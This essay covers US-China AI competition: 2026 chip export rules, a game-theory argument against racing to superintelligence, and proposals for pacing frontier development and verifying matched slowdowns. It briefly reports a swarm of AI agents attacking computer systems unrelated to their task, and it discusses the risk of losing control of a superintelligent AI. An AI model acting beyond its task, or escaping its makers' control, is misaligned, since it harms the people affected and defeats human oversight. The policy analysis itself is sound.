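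American policy moved back towards denying China chips in November 2026. A rule that took effect on November 19 covers Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than about 760 H200s' worth of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

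The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), contains both sides of the dispute. It commits the government to promoting American technology around the world and to keeping sensitive technology from those who might use it against the United States. Many members of Congress want stricter controls, and the House has passed a bill to extend them to remote access, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. At the end of November, the United States had approved sales, but Nvidia was not making them and China did not want them on a large scale.

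### The Manhattan Trap

A government can also try to widen its lead by speeding up its own AI development. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to develop AGI would defeat its own purpose. They accept the assumptions behind the race and ask what else follows from them.

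The first assumption is that artificial superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage requires AI that can defeat nuclear deterrence and a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The second assumption is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a country in such a race would face three dangers, one after another.

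To win a race to superintelligence, the United States would first have to avoid a war. If superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, then China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. The United States could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project this large would be hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat. Better security would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the results, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

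The winner would then have to control its AI. An AI that can defeat the world's armies would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Such an AI would probably come from very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to develop and test methods of control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a country that raced to protect democracy might lose its own.

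Katzke and Futerman think the dangers put countries in a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Many people instead think that countries will race anyway because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

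With these payoffs, a race can leave both sides worse off while one gains relative to the other. A country that races alone goes from level with its rival to ahead of it, but its own payoff falls from 10 to 2. A government would choose this only if it cared a great deal about relative gains, with k above 4 in Grieco's formula.

The payoffs also determine how much trust is necessary. A country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that an agreement could hold even if inspectors missed a great deal. But this result depends heavily on the payoff for racing while the other country holds back.

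| Payoff for racing alone | Confidence needed that the other side will hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| 10 or more | No confidence is enough |

A government that trusts its engineers to control the AI, and trusts itself with the power, might put the payoff for winning above 10, which would place it in a prisoner's dilemma after all. One optimistic government is enough to start a race, and even a pessimistic one might race if it distrusted its rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It will go ahead if it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control.

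They are hopeful about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary civilian AI. That expectation was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because the most capable systems of 2026 come from companies that also sell AI to the public and increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Inspectors can easily find a large data centre, but they would also have to know what it was being used for.

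The argument also doesn't apply to a slower kind of competition. If AI spreads gradually through armies and economies, a country can try to stay ahead without giving its rivals reason to fear sudden defeat. Sullivan later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" but manage the competition closely enough to keep it from turning into conflict.

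### The case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for seeking a lead in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and slow its adversaries by restricting their access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (quoted by Katzke and Futerman) and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its adversaries might eventually prefer those benefits to a contest they could not win.

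This plan uses a relative gain to produce absolute ones. The coalition would be strong enough to deter attack, and outsiders who accepted its terms would become richer and healthier. Anthropic argues that the countries in front can also shape the rules for AI, and a country that is a year ahead can spend some of that year on safety, whereas one that is level with its rival can't slow down without falling behind. Opponents of racing still have to say what would happen if an authoritarian government kept going and won.

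Much depends on whether outsiders believe the coalition's offer. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman point out that this gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear the plan. A government that expects permanent military inferiority has to rely on the coalition's goodwill for everything it is promised. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that risks on this scale extend beyond the coalition's borders. It proposes that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks help set the standards, and that a body with wider legitimacy have the power to certify dangerous systems.

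### Spending a lead

By 2026 Amodei was arguing for slower progress as well as a lead. That July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that automated AI research could advance faster than anyone could understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The 1,386 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for one to begin immediately.

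A leader that slows down alone shortens its lead, but perhaps by less than it seems. If a leader eight months ahead pauses for three months while its rival continues at the same speed, the lead falls to five months. But a rival that relies on copying may slow down too. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. The table applies this to the earlier example from Gan's model, in which the leader starts 8 levels ahead and normally gains one level a month.

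| Length of the leader's pause | Lead left if the follower keeps gaining 1 level a month | Lead left if the follower depends on copying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 levels | 5.4 levels |
| 6 months | 2 levels | 3.5 levels |
| 12 months | None; the follower is 4 levels ahead | 1.0 level |

Copying makes little difference in a short pause, because there is still plenty to copy, but in a long pause it determines who is ahead at the end. The calculation assumes that the follower does not do more of its own research in response, which it might if it saw a chance to overtake.

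*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei thought that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them well. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The agreed limits were intended to give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead.

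In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation to do this. It would include risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The government could also block training or releases that put the public at unacceptable risk. Amodei still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

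The main criticism is that these measures would gain too little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. By this estimate, the proposed waiting period would provide about a third of the shorter of the two delays Amodei had hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait inadequate, comparing it to braking from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour near a cliff in thick fog.

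The size of the American lead limits how long the United States can slow down alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years and that the American lead is much shorter. On this view, a domestic slowdown can reduce the risk but would still leave it substantial, and only an agreement with China could provide enough time. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei's disagreement with Lifland is therefore partly about how hard safety is. A lead of several months would cover a useful part of the safety work if that work took two years, but would hardly matter if it took ten.

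Others distrust the person proposing the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A leader has a selfish reason to support a limit that slows everyone equally, because it preserves the lead. But the proposed waiting period would not slow everyone equally, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities. The leading company would have to wait each time it moved ahead, while a company slightly behind might be free to use its own best model immediately.

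### Matching the delay

A matched delay works only if each side can check that the other is keeping to it. Embedded evaluators could check compliance among American companies. Lifland and colleagues suggest rules that auditors could check by measuring how companies use their computers. For example, a company might have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for secret work on better models. Companies would gain less from improving their models if they had to publish the results, so auditors would not have to judge whether a piece of research was really about safety.

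China would have to accept something similar. Before US-China talks on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged both governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. After the talks, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This may help in an emergency, but it does not let either government check how fast the other is developing AI.

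Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls. The controls lengthen the American lead, which gives the United States more time to spend on safety. But if both countries slowed their AI research equally while the United States kept China short of chips, the agreement would preserve a gap that China wants to close. China might still accept if it expected to fall further behind without an agreement, as it could if Huawei's output shrinks relative to Nvidia's. But the United States would then expect to gain more by continuing. If each government cares only about its relative position, and both make the same forecast of who will pull ahead, one of them will always have a reason to refuse. Both could want an equal slowdown if each expected to lose the race, or if both feared the technology more than they feared each other.
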